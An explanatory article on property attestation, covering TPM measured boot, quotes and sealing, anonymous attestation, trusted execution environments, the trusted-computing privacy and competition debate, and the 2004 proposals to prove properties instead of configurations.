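# Property attestation: proving properties of a computer or a machine-learning model without revealing its configuration

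## How a computer reports its configuration to a remote verifier

Property attestation proves to someone across a network that a computer has a stated property, without disclosing the computer's hardware and software. The property might be that the operating system keeps programs isolated from one another, or that the machine is free of a certain vulnerability. Poritz, Schunter and colleagues (2004) proposed the idea in *Property Attestation*, a report from IBM's Zurich laboratory, as an alternative to having a machine report its entire configuration, which is the scheme of an industry consortium called the Trusted Computing Group (TCG). Since 2023 researchers have also applied the idea to machine-learning models, where the property may concern the training data, the training itself or the outputs. Much of this work still relies on the TCG's mechanisms for reporting configurations, or on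 later hardware that works similarly.

Take a bank whose server is about to send account data to a customer's computer. The bank would like to know first that the computer is sound, meaning roughly that it started up with genuine software and nothing malicious underneath. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, a document of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), use much the same example: a bank's system might refuse to deal with a machine that it does not know to be in a good state. Simply asking the computer is no use, because malware that controls the operating system also controls the answer. In this exchange the customer's computer is the *prover*, the machine under examination, and the bank is the *verifier*, the remote party that wants assurance before it relies on the prover. (Standards documents usually call the prover the attester.)

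### Hashes, signatures and nonces

A cryptographic hash function H turns an input of any length into a short string of fixed length, 256 bits for the common function SHA-256. The same input always gives the same output, and nobody can feasibly find two inputs that share an output or work back from an output to an input. A program's hash therefore identifies it. A *measurement* is a hash of code or data taken before the computer uses it.

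Everything that follows depends on a secure hash function. If an attacker could build a malicious program with the same hash as a genuine one, no verifier would notice the swap. This is a concern for older security chips, which support only SHA-1, because researchers have found different inputs with the same SHA-1 hash. Fedorkow, Voit and Fitzgerald-McKay recommend newer chips for that reason in *Remote Integrity Verification of Network Devices Containing Trusted Platform Modules*, an IETF guide to checking routers and firewalls.

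A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The holder of the private key signs a message, and anyone with the public key can check that the message came from that holder and has not been altered since. The signature does not show when it was made, so malware could record a clean report and send it again later. To prevent this, the verifier first sends a *nonce*, a random number that it uses only once, and the prover must sign the nonce together with the report. If the signed nonce matches, the prover made the signature after the verifier sent the nonce. The contents of the report may still be old, because a machine can take its measurements at start-up and sign them much later, as Birkholz and colleagues point out.

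### Measured boot

Most modern PCs contain a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that stores measurements and signs reports of them, and Windows 11 requires one, according to Microsoft's *What's a Trusted Platform Module (TPM)?* The chip does not inspect the computer. Software has to supply it with measurements, and it does so while the machine starts, in a chain:

1. A small piece of trusted code runs first. It hashes the BIOS (the firmware that prepares the hardware), sends the hash to the TPM and starts the BIOS.
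2. The BIOS hashes the boot loader, sends the hash to the TPM and starts the boot loader.
3. The boot loader does the same with the kernel, the core of the operating system.
4. The operating system, if it supports this, goes on to hash drivers, programs and configuration files before it uses them.

Each stage hashes the next one *before* running it. A malicious boot loader can falsify every measurement that comes after its own, but the BIOS has already stored the boot loader's hash in the TPM, and no command can remove it without restarting the machine.

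Nothing measures the first piece of code. The verifier has to assume that it is right, and if it is wrong the rest of the chain is worthless. Fedorkow and colleagues note that the TPM cannot help here; the manufacturer has to protect that code by other means, for instance by making it impossible to change. Measured boot doesn't block anything either. Poritz and colleagues stress that untrusted code still runs, and only leaves a trace in the TPM. (Secure boot, a separate mechanism, does halt the start when a check fails.)

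The TPM stores these traces in a rather economical way. It has between eight and twenty-four registers for them, each just large enough for one hash, and a single register may have to account for thousands of measurements. Software cannot write a value of its choice into a register. It can only *extend* the register, which means that the chip computes

new value = H(old value, measurement)

where the comma stands for joining the two strings end to end. Asokan and Paverd, in *Remote Attestation*, a set of tutorial slides, work the rule through for three components. Let m₁, m₂ and m₃ be the measurements of the BIOS, the boot loader and the kernel, and let the register start at 0. Now suppose an attacker replaces the boot loader, so that its measurement becomes m₂′, and touches nothing else.

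| After measuring | Genuine boot loader | Altered boot loader |
|---|---|---|
| BIOS | R₁ = H(0, m₁) | R₁ = H(0, m₁) |
| Boot loader | R₂ = H(R₁, m₂) | R₂′ = H(R₁, m₂′) |
| Kernel | R₃ = H(R₂, m₃) | R₃′ = H(R₂′, m₃) |

The kernel is the same in both columns, but the final values differ because the input to the last step depends on the altered boot loader's hash. To hide the change, the attacker would need to find a fake measurement x for which H(R₂′, x) equals R₃, which would require inverting the hash function. Measuring the kernel before the boot loader would also change the final value, from H(H(R₁, m₂), m₃) to H(H(R₁, m₃), m₂).

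### The quote, the log and the reference values

When the bank's nonce arrives, the TPM signs it together with the register values to produce a *quote*. The private key used for signing never leaves the chip, so the operating system can pass the quote along but cannot alter it without invalidating the signature.

A register value is a hash of hashes, so it is hard to interpret on its own. The prover therefore sends a *log* with the quote, listing each measurement alongside a description such as a file path. The log is an ordinary, unsigned file that malware could edit, but the registers can be used to validate it, as the Linux kernel documentation's *TPM Event Log* explains. The bank starts from zero, folds in the logged measurements one by one with the same rule, and compares the result with the register value in the quote. If malware has deleted its own line, the two will not match.

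All this establishes only what the computer loaded. To decide whether that is acceptable, the bank compares the reported measurements with *reference values*, which are known-good measurements that typically come from the software's manufacturer in a signed list. Fedorkow and colleagues set out the verifier's checks in order. It should distrust the machine if the signature is wrong, the nonce is not the one it sent, the log does not reproduce the registers, an entry of interest has no matching reference value, or the evidence is too old. Which entries are of interest depends on the administrator, since one might treat a start from a removable drive as a breach and another as an authorised repair.

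The comparison takes more work once the operating system is running. Firmware loads the same components in the same order each time, so the register has one correct value and the bank needs the log only to find out what went wrong. After the operating system starts, programs load in an order that varies, so the register has no single correct value and the bank must check the log entry by entry. The whole procedure, in which a machine provides a signed report of the measurements of the software it has loaded, is *configuration attestation*. Most of the literature calls it binary attestation.

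An infected computer could still forward the bank's nonce to a healthy computer and return the healthy one's quote as its own. For network equipment, Fedorkow and colleagues prevent this with serial numbers. The manufacturer certifies one key that identifies the device and another that signs its quotes, and puts the same serial number in both certificates. This suits a router, whose owner has no wish to hide its identity, but a bank's customer may object to revealing the same serial number in every transaction.

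### Sealing

The registers can also protect data without a remote party. *Sealing* means encrypting data so that the hardware releases it only to a specified configuration. According to Microsoft's *TPM fundamentals*, the TPM unwraps a sealed key only when the measurements have the values they had when it created the key. BitLocker, the disk encryption in Windows, relies on this. If someone starts a stolen laptop with a different operating system, the register values differ and the TPM does not release the disk key.

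A legitimate update changes the values too. *A Protocol for Property-Based Attestation* warns that a patch can lock owners out of their own data. BitLocker handles Windows updates automatically, but the user has to suspend protection for some other updates. According to Microsoft, BitLocker stores the key unencrypted during the suspension, then seals it again to the new measurements.

### Hiding the machine and hiding its configuration

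Each TPM has one permanent key, the endorsement key, which the manufacturer certifies. If the chip signed its quotes with that key, verifiers could link everything its owner did. Asokan and Paverd give the example of a user who appears to one verifier as Clark Kent and to another as Superman, but signs with the same key under both names. Giving all TPMs the same key would prevent this linking, but Camenisch (2007) observes in *Direct Anonymous Attestation Explained* that if someone extracted the key from one chip, verifiers could no longer tell real chips from fakes.

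The TCG's first solution was an intermediary, the Privacy-CA (privacy certification authority). The TPM generates a fresh key for signing quotes, uses its endorsement key to show the authority that it is a genuine chip, and gets back a certificate for the fresh key. The bank sees only the fresh key and the certificate. But the authority takes part in every transaction and knows which chip each key belongs to, so the bank can identify the chip if the authority shares its records.

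*Direct Anonymous Attestation* (Brickell, Camenisch and Chen, 2004) describes a scheme, DAA, that removes the intermediary and that the TCG adopted. An issuer, such as the manufacturer, certifies a secret key f that the TPM holds. The TPM then proves to each verifier that it holds a certified key, without showing the certificate. It does this with a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the verifier that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. The TPM also reveals the number N = ζ^f, and proves that it computed N correctly, so that verifiers can detect stolen keys. The number ζ belongs to a mathematical group in which nobody can feasibly recover f from N. A verifier with a list of leaked keys raises ζ to each of them and checks whether any result equals N.

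The choice of ζ determines how anonymous the user is. If ζ is chosen at random for each visit, nobody can link two visits. If ζ is derived from the verifier's name, a bank acting as verifier can recognise a returning machine but cannot match it with a machine that visits a shop.

DAA conceals which machine produced the quote, but not what the machine runs. Property attestation addresses the second problem. Chen and colleagues call the two aims "completely orthogonal", which is true of the cryptography. In practice, however, Asokan and Paverd point out that a full list of someone's software can work as a fingerprint, so the log may identify a machine that DAA has made anonymous.

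### What a measurement leaves out

A measurement covers code as the machine loaded it, so the register doesn't change if an attacker later exploits a bug in the running program. In return-oriented programming, one of the attacks that Asokan and Paverd mention, the attacker strings together fragments of the program's legitimate code, which leaves no new file to measure. Chen and colleagues add that an attacker can change memory that the operating system has temporarily moved to disk. C-FLAT, a 2016 prototype that Asokan and Paverd helped to build, tries to extend attestation to running code by hashing the path a program takes through its instructions. But it ran a single-purpose program on a Raspberry Pi, and Fedorkow and colleagues set aside continuous attestation of a full operating system as a considerably larger problem.

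A measurement also identifies code without describing what the code does. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), in *AMD SEV-SNP*, call this "identity, not behavior": a system image with a backdoor still gets an accurate measurement, which doesn't reveal the backdoor. If the bank concludes from a matching hash that the customer's kernel is safe, it is relying on the judgment of whoever drew up the reference values.

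### Trusted execution environments

With a TPM, the bank has to judge everything from the BIOS upward. A *trusted execution environment* (TEE) is a processor feature that reduces this work by isolating code and data from the rest of the machine, and it can attest to them. The hardware encrypts the protected memory, detects tampering with it, and signs a measurement of the software inside with a key that the verifier can trace to the chip's manufacturer. The bank no longer has to trust the machine's other software, but it does have to trust the manufacturer and the chip's resistance to attack.

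Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) protect an *enclave*, a portion of a single program, even from the operating system. The report covers only the enclave's code and configuration, so a verifier has far less to recognise. But developers had to write software specially for enclaves, and *EnclaveX* (2026) attributes SGX's limited adoption to that complexity, along with poor compatibility and slow performance.

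Newer designs, mainly Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and AMD's SEV-SNP, protect a *confidential virtual machine*, which runs a whole operating system with unmodified programs. They protect it from the cloud company's hypervisor, the software that runs many virtual machines on one physical computer. SEV-SNP measures the virtual machine's initial image and signs the report with a key derived from fuses that AMD sets in the chip during manufacture. A verifier still needs reference values for that image, and measurement has the same limits as before.

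These virtual machines are now ordinary commercial products. *Trusted-Execution Environment (TEE) for Solving the Replication Crisis in Academia* (2026) describes TDX and SEV-SNP as mature and ready for production. It lists TDX as available on Microsoft's and Google's clouds, and SEV-SNP on Microsoft's, Google's and Amazon's. SGX remains available on several clouds.

For machine learning, the protection has to cover the graphics processors (GPUs) that do most of the computing. NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell chips have a confidential mode that encrypts traffic between the processor and the GPU. The verifier receives two reports, one for the virtual machine and one for the GPU. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) reports that most enterprise hardware providers in decentralised computing networks use TDX processors, often paired with these GPUs.

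The protection reduces speed only modestly if the operator sets the system up well. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compared the same workloads on one machine with the protection on and off. The protection reduced throughput by about 1 to 3% when running a language model and by 10 to 13% when training on eight GPUs. With poorly configured software, the reduction was 30 to 40%.

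## Deciding whether to check a configuration or a property

The bank wants to know whether its customer's computer is sound, but configuration attestation gives it a list of everything the computer has loaded. People argued publicly about the uses of such a list for about two years before anyone proposed reporting properties instead, and the researchers who proposed this took several of their arguments from that dispute.

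### The dispute over trusted computing

The TCG grew out of an alliance that Compaq, HP, IBM, Intel and Microsoft formed to put a standard security chip in PCs. Microsoft also had a larger project of its own, first called Palladium and later the Next-Generation Secure Computing Base (NGSCB), which it planned to ship with a future version of Windows. Microsoft (2003) described the NGSCB's central component, the nexus, as the kernel of a second, isolated set of software that would run beside Windows. Programs under the nexus could hide their memory from Windows, seal data and attest to a remote party.

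Ross Anderson, a security researcher at Cambridge, attacked both projects in his widely translated *`Trusted Computing' Frequently Asked Questions* (2003). He argued that they would move control of a PC from its owner to whoever wrote its software. He feared political censorship, and he expected the largest economic effect to be a stronger position for established companies. A law firm that wants to replace Microsoft Office with the free OpenOffice has to install the program, train its staff and convert its files. If the firm held protected documents from a thousand clients, it would also need a signed certificate from each client before it could convert anything. Few firms would do this, so Microsoft could raise its prices.

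In *Clarifying Misinformation on TCPA*, Safford (2002) of IBM had already replied to an earlier version of Anderson's text. He pointed out that the TPM only responds to requests and cannot start a program, stop one or check one against a list. Anderson had described lists of approved hardware and revoked serial numbers, but Safford found neither in the specification or any product. The chip also had little protection against an owner who attacked it physically, which made it a poor basis for digital rights management (DRM), the software that stops people copying films and music.

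Safford was right that the chip itself doesn't block software. Even *Trusted Computing* (Schoen, 2003), a critique written for the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, accepted that neither the TCG's design nor Microsoft's would by itself stop anyone from using any operating system, program or file. Schoen objected to remote attestation, which Safford's reply barely addresses. If a website can refuse to deal with customers until they remove a program, it doesn't need to block the program on their machines.

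Some online banks at the time claimed to require Microsoft's browser. Customers who preferred another one set it to identify itself as Internet Explorer, and the bank could not tell the difference. MSN, Microsoft's web portal, briefly turned away rival browsers, and users got around the block in the same way. A signed quote would prevent this workaround. Schoen's other main example was Samba, a free program whose developers had studied Microsoft's file-sharing protocol closely enough that a Samba server could replace a Windows one. If Windows required an attestation before sharing files, Microsoft could lock Samba out permanently.

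Defenders of the design replied that attestation was voluntary, since an owner could decline to attest or turn the chip off. That is true, but an owner who declines may be unable to use the bank. The Article 29 Working Party, the European Union's advisory body on data protection, took a similar view in its *Working Document on Trusted Computing Platforms* (January 2004). It found the technology potentially useful in company networks but the benefit to consumers less clear, and it expected the chip to become "a necessary feature to participate in the information society". Windows 11 now requires a TPM, but Schoen was worried about owners having to show the chip's reports to every website, which is a much greater imposition than having to own the chip.

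### Letting the owner change the report

Schoen's remedy was Owner Override, which would let an owner sitting at the machine make it produce a quote describing whatever software she chose. Malware could not do the same, so a quote would still reveal changes the owner didn't know about. Companies would lose nothing, because they own their employees' machines and only the owner can use the override. Schoen accepted that some other uses of attestation would stop working. A game server could no longer detect players who cheat, and a project that farms out calculations to volunteers could not rely on their machines. In general, a verifier could use a quote to check a machine's software only if it trusted the machine's owner.

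A few days earlier, *Improving End-user Security and Trustworthiness of TCG-Platforms* (Kursawe and Stüble, 2003) had proposed a similar scheme with a safeguard for the verifier. The owner could tell the TPM to report a substitute for a register value. The TPM would add the true value to the quote, encrypted so that only the chip's manufacturer could read it. The paper's example is a bank that accepts liability if the customer uses approved banking software. If the customer later takes the bank to court, the manufacturer or the court decrypts the true value to find out what the customer was running.

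This stops the bank from turning away a customer because she uses Linux. Malware that alters a measured component would still show, because the chip makes the swap only when it measures the exact value the owner named. But the bank cannot tell whether the configuration behind a substitute is safe until a court opens the record, long after the bank has sent the data. A year later, Stüble himself and a new co-author made the criticism that the provider cannot verify the property while the customer is online.

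### Three papers in 2004

Three groups then reached much the same conclusion within about four months. The IBM report by Poritz and colleagues is dated 10 May 2004. Haldar, Chandra and Franz (2004) presented *Semantic Remote Attestation* at a symposium on virtual machines the same month, and Sadeghi and Stüble followed with *Property-based Attestation for Computing Platforms* in September.

The three groups had different objections to configuration attestation. Poritz and colleagues objected that it scales badly, invades privacy and favours particular vendors. Haldar and colleagues cared most about behaviour. They wrote that a server needs to check whether a client's program obeys some security policy, not whether it is Outlook 5.1. Sadeghi and Stüble worried above all about competition. Both Poritz's group and Sadeghi and Stüble relied on third parties to state which software has which property,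 whereas Haldar's group had a Java virtual machine (the layer of software that runs Java programs) examine the programs itself.

In a January 2005 blog post, *Property-based Remote Attestation*, Bechtold judged Sadeghi and Stüble's approach easier to implement than Haldar's and useful for more applications. He also wondered whether any of these proposals would ever be used outside research.

### How many configurations the verifier must know

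Suppose the bank accepts three versions of each of ten components, such as the firmware, boot loader, kernel and browser. If the versions can be combined freely, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 acceptable configurations. Each produces a different final register value, even if the components always load in the same order. Poritz and colleagues therefore object that the verifier has to know the hashes of all combinations of all components.

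The obvious reply is that the bank can look up each entry in the log separately, so it needs only 3 × 10 = 30 hashes. The difference grows quickly with new releases:

| Accepted versions | Whole configurations | Component hashes |
|---|---|---|
| Three of each component | 3¹⁰ = 59,049 | 30 |
| A fourth version of one component | 4 × 3⁹ = 78,732 | 31 |
| A fourth version of every component | 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 | 40 |

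So the argument from scale fails in its simplest form. (Even without a log, a computer could work out all 59,049 register values from the 30 hashes in well under a second. With a hundred components it could not, because 3¹⁰⁰ is about 5 × 10⁴⁷.)

The reply assumes that each component comes in only a handful of versions, which Haldar and colleagues doubted. Vendors at the time issued many separate patches, and users chose which ones to install. Ten independent patches to one program give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible versions, even if the order of installation makes no difference. The bank's list would always be out of date. Worse, customers might delay a security patch because the bank did not yet recognise the patched version, and the check would then make their computers less safe. The problem is smaller when each of a vendor's updates replaces the one before, because the list then grows by one entry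 at a time. Haldar and colleagues agree that a verifier can cope with that.

Looking up components one at a time can also miss problems that occur only when two acceptable components run together, such as a new kernel ignoring a setting that an older firewall program depends on. Ten components make 45 pairs, and each pair can occur in nine combinations of versions, so testing every pair would take 405 tests, not counting combinations of three or more components. The log also doesn't help with sealing, because the TPM never reads it to determine whether to release a key.

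Then somebody has to decide whether each of the 30 hashes should be on the list. Property attestation passes that work to a *certifier*, a third party that states which configurations or components have a given property. If a thousand banks each examined 30 components, they would make 30,000 examinations, while one certifier could make 30 on behalf of them all. The banks could get part of that saving under configuration attestation by sharing a list. The vendors' own signed lists of reference values are not enough to decide what should be on it because, as Poritz and colleagues note, a verifier may believe a vendor about which product a hash belongs to and still not take the vendor's word that the product is secure.

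### What the verifier can do with the list

Sadeghi and Stüble point out that anyone who receives or intercepts a log of exact software versions can attack known vulnerabilities in those versions without first probing the machine. Encrypting the connection protects the log from eavesdroppers, but not from a dishonest verifier or from someone who breaks into an honest verifier that stores its customers' logs. The argument is sound, but how much it matters is hard to judge, because an attacker can often identify an operating system from the way it responds on a network. Sadeghi and Stüble mention this fingerprinting but do not consider it further.

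Data-protection law is another reason to check a property rather than a configuration. The Working Party reminded the TCG that systems should process as little personal data as possible, and a full inventory of someone's software is a lot to collect to answer a yes-or-no question.

Property attestation reduces what a machine discloses about its configuration but doesn't eliminate the disclosure. Poritz and colleagues describe a verifier that trusts only one software vendor to vouch for properties. A machine that proves any property to this verifier also reveals that it runs only that vendor's software. They suggest that an owner might reasonably refuse to attest under such a narrow policy.

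Checking configurations could harm competition even if nobody intended it. A film company that wanted to protect its films would have to examine every operating system at every patch level. It couldn't, so it would examine the two or three most common and reject the rest. According to Sadeghi and Stüble, this would isolate Linux, OpenOffice and WINE (a program that runs Windows software on Linux) however secure they were. They also imagine large vendors and film companies doing this on purpose. In 2004 all of this was a forecast, and they acknowledge that most complaints about trusted computing were speculative. But the browser checks at banks and MSN show that some companies were already inclined to exclude certain software and lacked only a reliable way to do it.

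A verifier that learns only that a machine isolates its processes cannot reject the machine for running Linux. But a Linux machine can prove this property only if a certifier has examined its software, and someone has to pay for the examination. Anderson had predicted that a Linux system would need an evaluation expensive enough to keep out volunteer developers. Safford called this pure invention, and he was right about the TPM, because nobody certified code for it. Property attestation that relies on certifiers does require someone to certify code, so it brings back a form of the cost that Anderson feared. A popular commercial system will probably find a sponsor more easily than an obscure free one.

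Property attestation does not meet Schoen's deeper objection, that attestation lets other people enforce rules on a computer against its owner's wishes. Sadeghi and Stüble suggest that film companies might publish a profile of the properties that DRM requires. An owner who dislikes DRM gains nothing from proving anonymously that her machine enforces it. She can choose between several products that enforce DRM, which is better than having one imposed, but all of them still restrict her against her wishes.

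### Updates and sealed data

Patches can lock owners out of sealed data, and Sadeghi and Stüble add that the same can happen with backups. An owner who restores a backup to a second, equally safe computer may find that its chip will not release the key.

For an owner's own files, this is a nuisance that good software can handle, as BitLocker does with Windows updates. Microsoft said in 2003 that NGSCB programs would be able to encrypt data so that another NGSCB machine could open it. The problem is harder when a film company's player sealed a film or a word processor sealed a document, because the owner cannot reseal the data to a new configuration unless that program allows it. Kursawe and Stüble warned that OpenOffice might never get the keys to a rival program's documents, and that an operating system that sealed its whole disk would keep other systems from reading it.

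Sealing data to a property would prevent accidental lock-in, because the data would stay readable after any change that preserved the property, including a change of vendor. A company that wants to lock its customers in can still seal data to exact hashes.

### From a hash to a guarantee

Haldar and colleagues thought the most serious fault of configuration attestation was that it identifies a program but does not show how it behaves, so the verifier has to trust the vendor's claim that the program is safe.

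This objection is correct, and a certifier only partly answers it. The certifier still starts from a hash and states that the software with this hash has a given property. If it has overlooked a bug, the statement is false, and the cryptography will pass it on to the verifier unchanged. Using a certifier is still an improvement because a named party has made a definite claim that can be disputed or withdrawn, whereas previously the verifier had to infer a claim from a program's presence on a list.

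Haldar's own approach goes further because the virtual machine checks what a program does. The verifier still needs ordinary hashes for everything up to and including the virtual machine, so the method reduces the amount of software the verifier must trust but doesn't eliminate it. Bechtold adds two limits in a post with the same title as Haldar's paper, *Semantic Remote Attestation*. It was unclear whether the checks could cover everything a verifier might ask about, and they worked only for programs in Java and similar languages.

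### Eight requirements for an ideal mechanism

Sadeghi and Stüble set out what a perfect mechanism would do:

1. *Security.* It vouches only for configurations that a certifier has approved.
2. *Accountability.* Everyone has to trust the certifier, but people can find out if it misbehaves.
3. *Revocability.* The certifier can withdraw approval from particular hardware, for instance after someone breaks a type of TPM.
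4. *Non-discrimination.* Verifiers cannot favour chosen configurations, and do not learn which one a machine has.
5. *Unlinkability.* A verifier cannot tell that two attestations came from the same machine.
6. *Availability.* Sealed data stays accessible after any change that leaves the machine's properties as they were.
7. *Privacy.* Users control which properties their machines attest.
8. *Reduced complexity.* The additions to the hardware are small and cheap.

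Non-discrimination and accountability can conflict when the certifier decides whether to publish its list of approved configurations. If the list is public, a verifier can still exclude Linux by accepting only properties whose lists leave Linux out. Sadeghi and Stüble noticed this and concluded that full non-discrimination requires a way to keep the list secret. But if outsiders can't read the list, they can't easily catch the certifier approving a configuration it shouldn't have.

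Withdrawing approval is awkward for a related reason. When someone finds a bug that destroys a certified property, verifiers have to start rejecting the affected configuration, and they are not supposed to know which configuration they are looking at. Sadeghi and Stüble mention certificates that expire quickly, and call that solution simple but unsatisfying. With broken chips, the conflict is with unlinkability. Balfe, Gallery and colleagues (2008), in *Challenges for Trusted Computing*, note that under the anonymous scheme DAA the issuer cannot connect a chip's permanent key with its anonymous credential. If the permanent key leaks, the issuer does not know which credential to cancel. (DAA's own check for stolen keys works only if the verifier has the chip's other secret, f.)

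Security and availability conflict whenever a patch comes out. Under the security requirement, the patched system must not attest to the property until a certifier has examined it, and data sealed to the property should stay sealed until then too. A certifier can avoid this problem by examining patches before release, but if it falls behind, it causes the same delay that Haldar and colleagues complained of.

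Keeping the cost low conflicts with most of the other requirements. Sadeghi and Stüble come closest to meeting them all by building the check into the TPM, but this makes the chip more expensive. Software can do the check without changes to the chip, but an update to that software can itself cut off access to sealed data. Letting users control what to attest has the same weakness as the voluntary attestation that Schoen criticised, because a customer can refuse only if she can manage without the service.

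### Where configuration attestation is enough

Poritz and colleagues concede that configuration attestation can be practical and efficient where machines have stable configurations, such as a company network in which every device should have one of a few approved set-ups. The company chose the software, so it learns nothing private from the attestation report, and no outside vendor is entitled to equal treatment. Haldar and colleagues say much the same of cash machines, which a single manufacturer builds to a rigid specification. Configuration attestation suits a company that rents a confidential virtual machine and built the image itself even better, because the company has only one hash to check and knows exactly what software it represents.

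The proposals to replace configuration attestation also still use it. In the IBM design, an intermediary examines the customer's machine and reports its properties to the bank, which then has to decide whether the intermediary is sound. Poritz and colleagues have the bank check the intermediary's configuration, assuming that only a few standard versions of the intermediary will exist.

One way to choose between the two methods is to try to write down the list of hashes that the verifier should accept. Configuration attestation is enough if the verifier can complete the list, keep it up to date and give its own reasons for trusting each entry, and if the machine's owner doesn't object to showing what the machine runs. It is also the simpler method, since no certifier has to state properties. If any of those conditions fails, property attestation is worth considering, provided that the verifier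 can state the property it needs and both sides trust a certifier that will keep examining new versions. The last condition is hard to meet. In 2008, Balfe and colleagues found that even the certificates needed for ordinary TPM attestation were still largely unavailable.

A bank can quickly list the acceptable configurations of its own cash machines. To check its customers' laptops the same way, it would have to update the list for every patch to every program a customer might install, and customers could reasonably ask why the bank needs to know what software they run.

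## Stating the property and choosing who vouches for it

If the bank wants its customers' laptops to prove a property instead of revealing their configuration, it must be able to state the property. The 2004 papers were imprecise about what a property is. Sadeghi and Stüble defined it informally as something that describes an aspect of a machine's behaviour with respect to some requirement. For example, a machine might keep its processes strictly apart, or have built-in measures that conform to privacy law.

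Poritz and colleagues gave widely varied examples. A version of SUSE Linux could prove that it had passed an evaluation under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for testing products against published security requirements. A company could certify that certain files belong to its standard installation, which is hardly more than a configuration check. A server farm could assure its customers that it would very probably be available around the clock. This last property is a forecast that depends on power supplies and repair staff as well as software, so a TPM's measurements can provide little evidence for it.

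Sadeghi and Stüble suggested *property profiles* to stop every verifier inventing its own properties. These are documents that list requirements without naming any product. Consumers might agree on a profile for privacy, and film companies on one for copy protection. A certifier would then examine a configuration and issue a *property certificate*, its signature on the configuration and the property together. A profile gives the bank something definite to refer to, but an evaluator still has to interpret its prose. Sadeghi and Stüble admitted that not even the film companies could yet specify formally what they wanted.

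Loose wording causes trouble when a verifier combines claims from different sources. One certifier might say that a system isolates its programs even though they share a clipboard, while another would not. *Attestation* (Coker, Guttman and colleagues, 2008) therefore requires, as one of its five principles for attestation systems, that claims have an explicit meaning, so that a verifier can draw valid conclusions from several at once.

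### A property as a list of configurations

Chen, Löhr and colleagues (2008), in *Property-Based Attestation without a Trusted Third Party*, found a way to make the definition exact. The prover and the verifier first agree on a set of configurations that they both consider to have the property:

CS = {cs₁, cs₂, …, csₙ}

A configuration cs then has the property if and only if cs ∈ CS. A computer can check this, and the paper can prove theorems about it. But the definition no longer mentions behaviour. The property is just membership of the list, and the list doesn't include reasons for its entries. If a patch leaves a system's behaviour unchanged, the patched system still lacks the property until the two parties add its new configuration to the list. The paper leaves how to determine "meaningful properties" to future work.

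This list also contains whole configurations, so it is again long, with 59,049 entries for a laptop that has ten components and three possible versions of each. In the 2008 protocol, the proof contains one 160-bit number for each listed configuration plus one more, or about 1.2 megabytes for this list. The TPM does the same amount of work however long the list is, but the rest of the computation grows with the list.

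A short list takes less work to prove but gives less privacy. If the list has four configurations, a verifier who guesses will be right a quarter of the time. Chen and colleagues also warn against repeated runs with different lists, because the configuration of a machine that passes several times must be on every one of those lists. If the bank chooses the lists and always includes half of the remaining candidates, each run eliminates half of them whether the proof succeeds or fails, so sixteen runs are enough to identify one configuration out of 59,049. The prover therefore needs its own policy to reject short lists and prevent this kind of repeated questioning.

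### Control, analysis and delegation

Someone still has to work out which configurations have the property. Chen and colleagues (2006) divided the ways of doing this into control, analysis and delegation.

*Control* means making the machine behave as the property requires while it runs. One example is SELinux, a set of access controls in the Linux kernel that enforces a written policy about what each program may do. The machine attests both SELinux and the policy. If the policy stops every other program from reading the banking program's files, the bank doesn't need to know which browser the customer uses, but it does need someone to read the policy and confirm that it has this effect.

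*Analysis* means examining the code itself. With proof-carrying code, a program comes with a formal proof that it has some property, such as never writing outside its own memory. The receiving machine checks the proof mechanically, so it doesn't have to trust the program's author. This works only for properties that someone has expressed in formal logic, and Sadeghi and Stüble regarded it as a long-term prospect.

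*Delegation* means relying on a certifier. A certifier can read code, run tests or use its judgment, so it can handle properties that no existing program can check. Sadeghi and Stüble chose certificates for this reason, although they would have preferred automatic derivation.

A verifier can also accept more than one of these. Sirer, de Bruijn and colleagues, in *Logical Attestation*, describe an operating system called Nexus in which every claim takes the form "P says S", so that it always carries the name of whoever is vouching. Their example is a file that a program may read only if the program cannot leak it to the disk or the network. The program can qualify in two ways:

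- A company certifies the hash of a program as trustworthy, and Nexus confirms that the process asking for the file is running the program with that hash.
- An analyser traces which other processes this one can send messages to, directly or through intermediaries, and reports that no route leads to the disk or the network.

The analyser can approve a program that no company has looked at, which removes the advantage that popular software has under certification. But Nexus has to identify the analyser too, and the file's owner needs a reason to trust it. Analysis reduces the number of programs that somebody must vouch for in advance, perhaps to just the analyser.

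### Semantic remote attestation

Haldar and colleagues built their scheme on analyzing a program's code and controlling its execution. Java suits both, because its compiled form, bytecode, keeps much of the original program's structure, and the virtual machine that runs the bytecode controls everything the program does. Their TrustedVM is a Java virtual machine that uses this analysis and control to respond to a remote server's queries about a program.

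The server must check the hashes of the TrustedVM, the operating system underneath, and Java's standard libraries. It includes the libraries because an attacker could weaken the library class that enforces the virtual machine's security rules without changing the virtual machine itself. The server then sends a request, or a piece of checking code, to an attestation service in the TrustedVM, which runs the check and returns the result.

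The check may cover the program's structure; for instance, the server might require a restricted interface that rules out arbitrary network connections. It may also cover the program's inputs or its state at some point while it runs, neither of which a hash taken at loading can show. If a program passes some checks and fails others, the server can trust it with less instead of ending the exchange.

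The first of the group's two prototypes was a file-sharing network modelled on Gnutella, whose members accepted each other's messages without checking them. An attacker could flood such a network with false search results that all pointed to one victim's computer, overwhelming it with requests. Haldar and colleagues changed Java's networking code so that a "protocol watcher", sent by the server, could inspect each outgoing message. The watcher checked that a machine announcing its presence gave its own address, and that a file offered in a search result existed on the machine offering it.

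Sending 5,000 messages between two computers took 9.5 to 10.2 seconds whether or not the watcher was running. The group had expected this because the checks were simple and the network caused most of the delay, so the result is weak evidence of how much a demanding analysis would slow messaging. The watcher also worked with any client program that used the protocol, which is the aim of property attestation. However, it would accept any file with the right name, whatever the file contained, and the prototype did not handle messages that one member relays for another.

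The other prototype concerned GIMPS, a volunteer project that searches for Mersenne primes (primes of the form 2ⁿ − 1). GIMPS gives its heaviest calculations to the fastest machines and simpler factoring work to the slowest. Its volunteers used many different client programs, and even the same program could give slightly different results on different hardware. In the prototype, the server sent each TrustedVM a test suite that timed a fast Fourier transform, the most expensive step in the calculation, and measured the accuracy of the machine's sine and cosine functions. The server could then choose suitable work for the machine and estimate how reliable its answers would be. The property belongs to the whole machine, and the server determines it by experiment, without a certifier.

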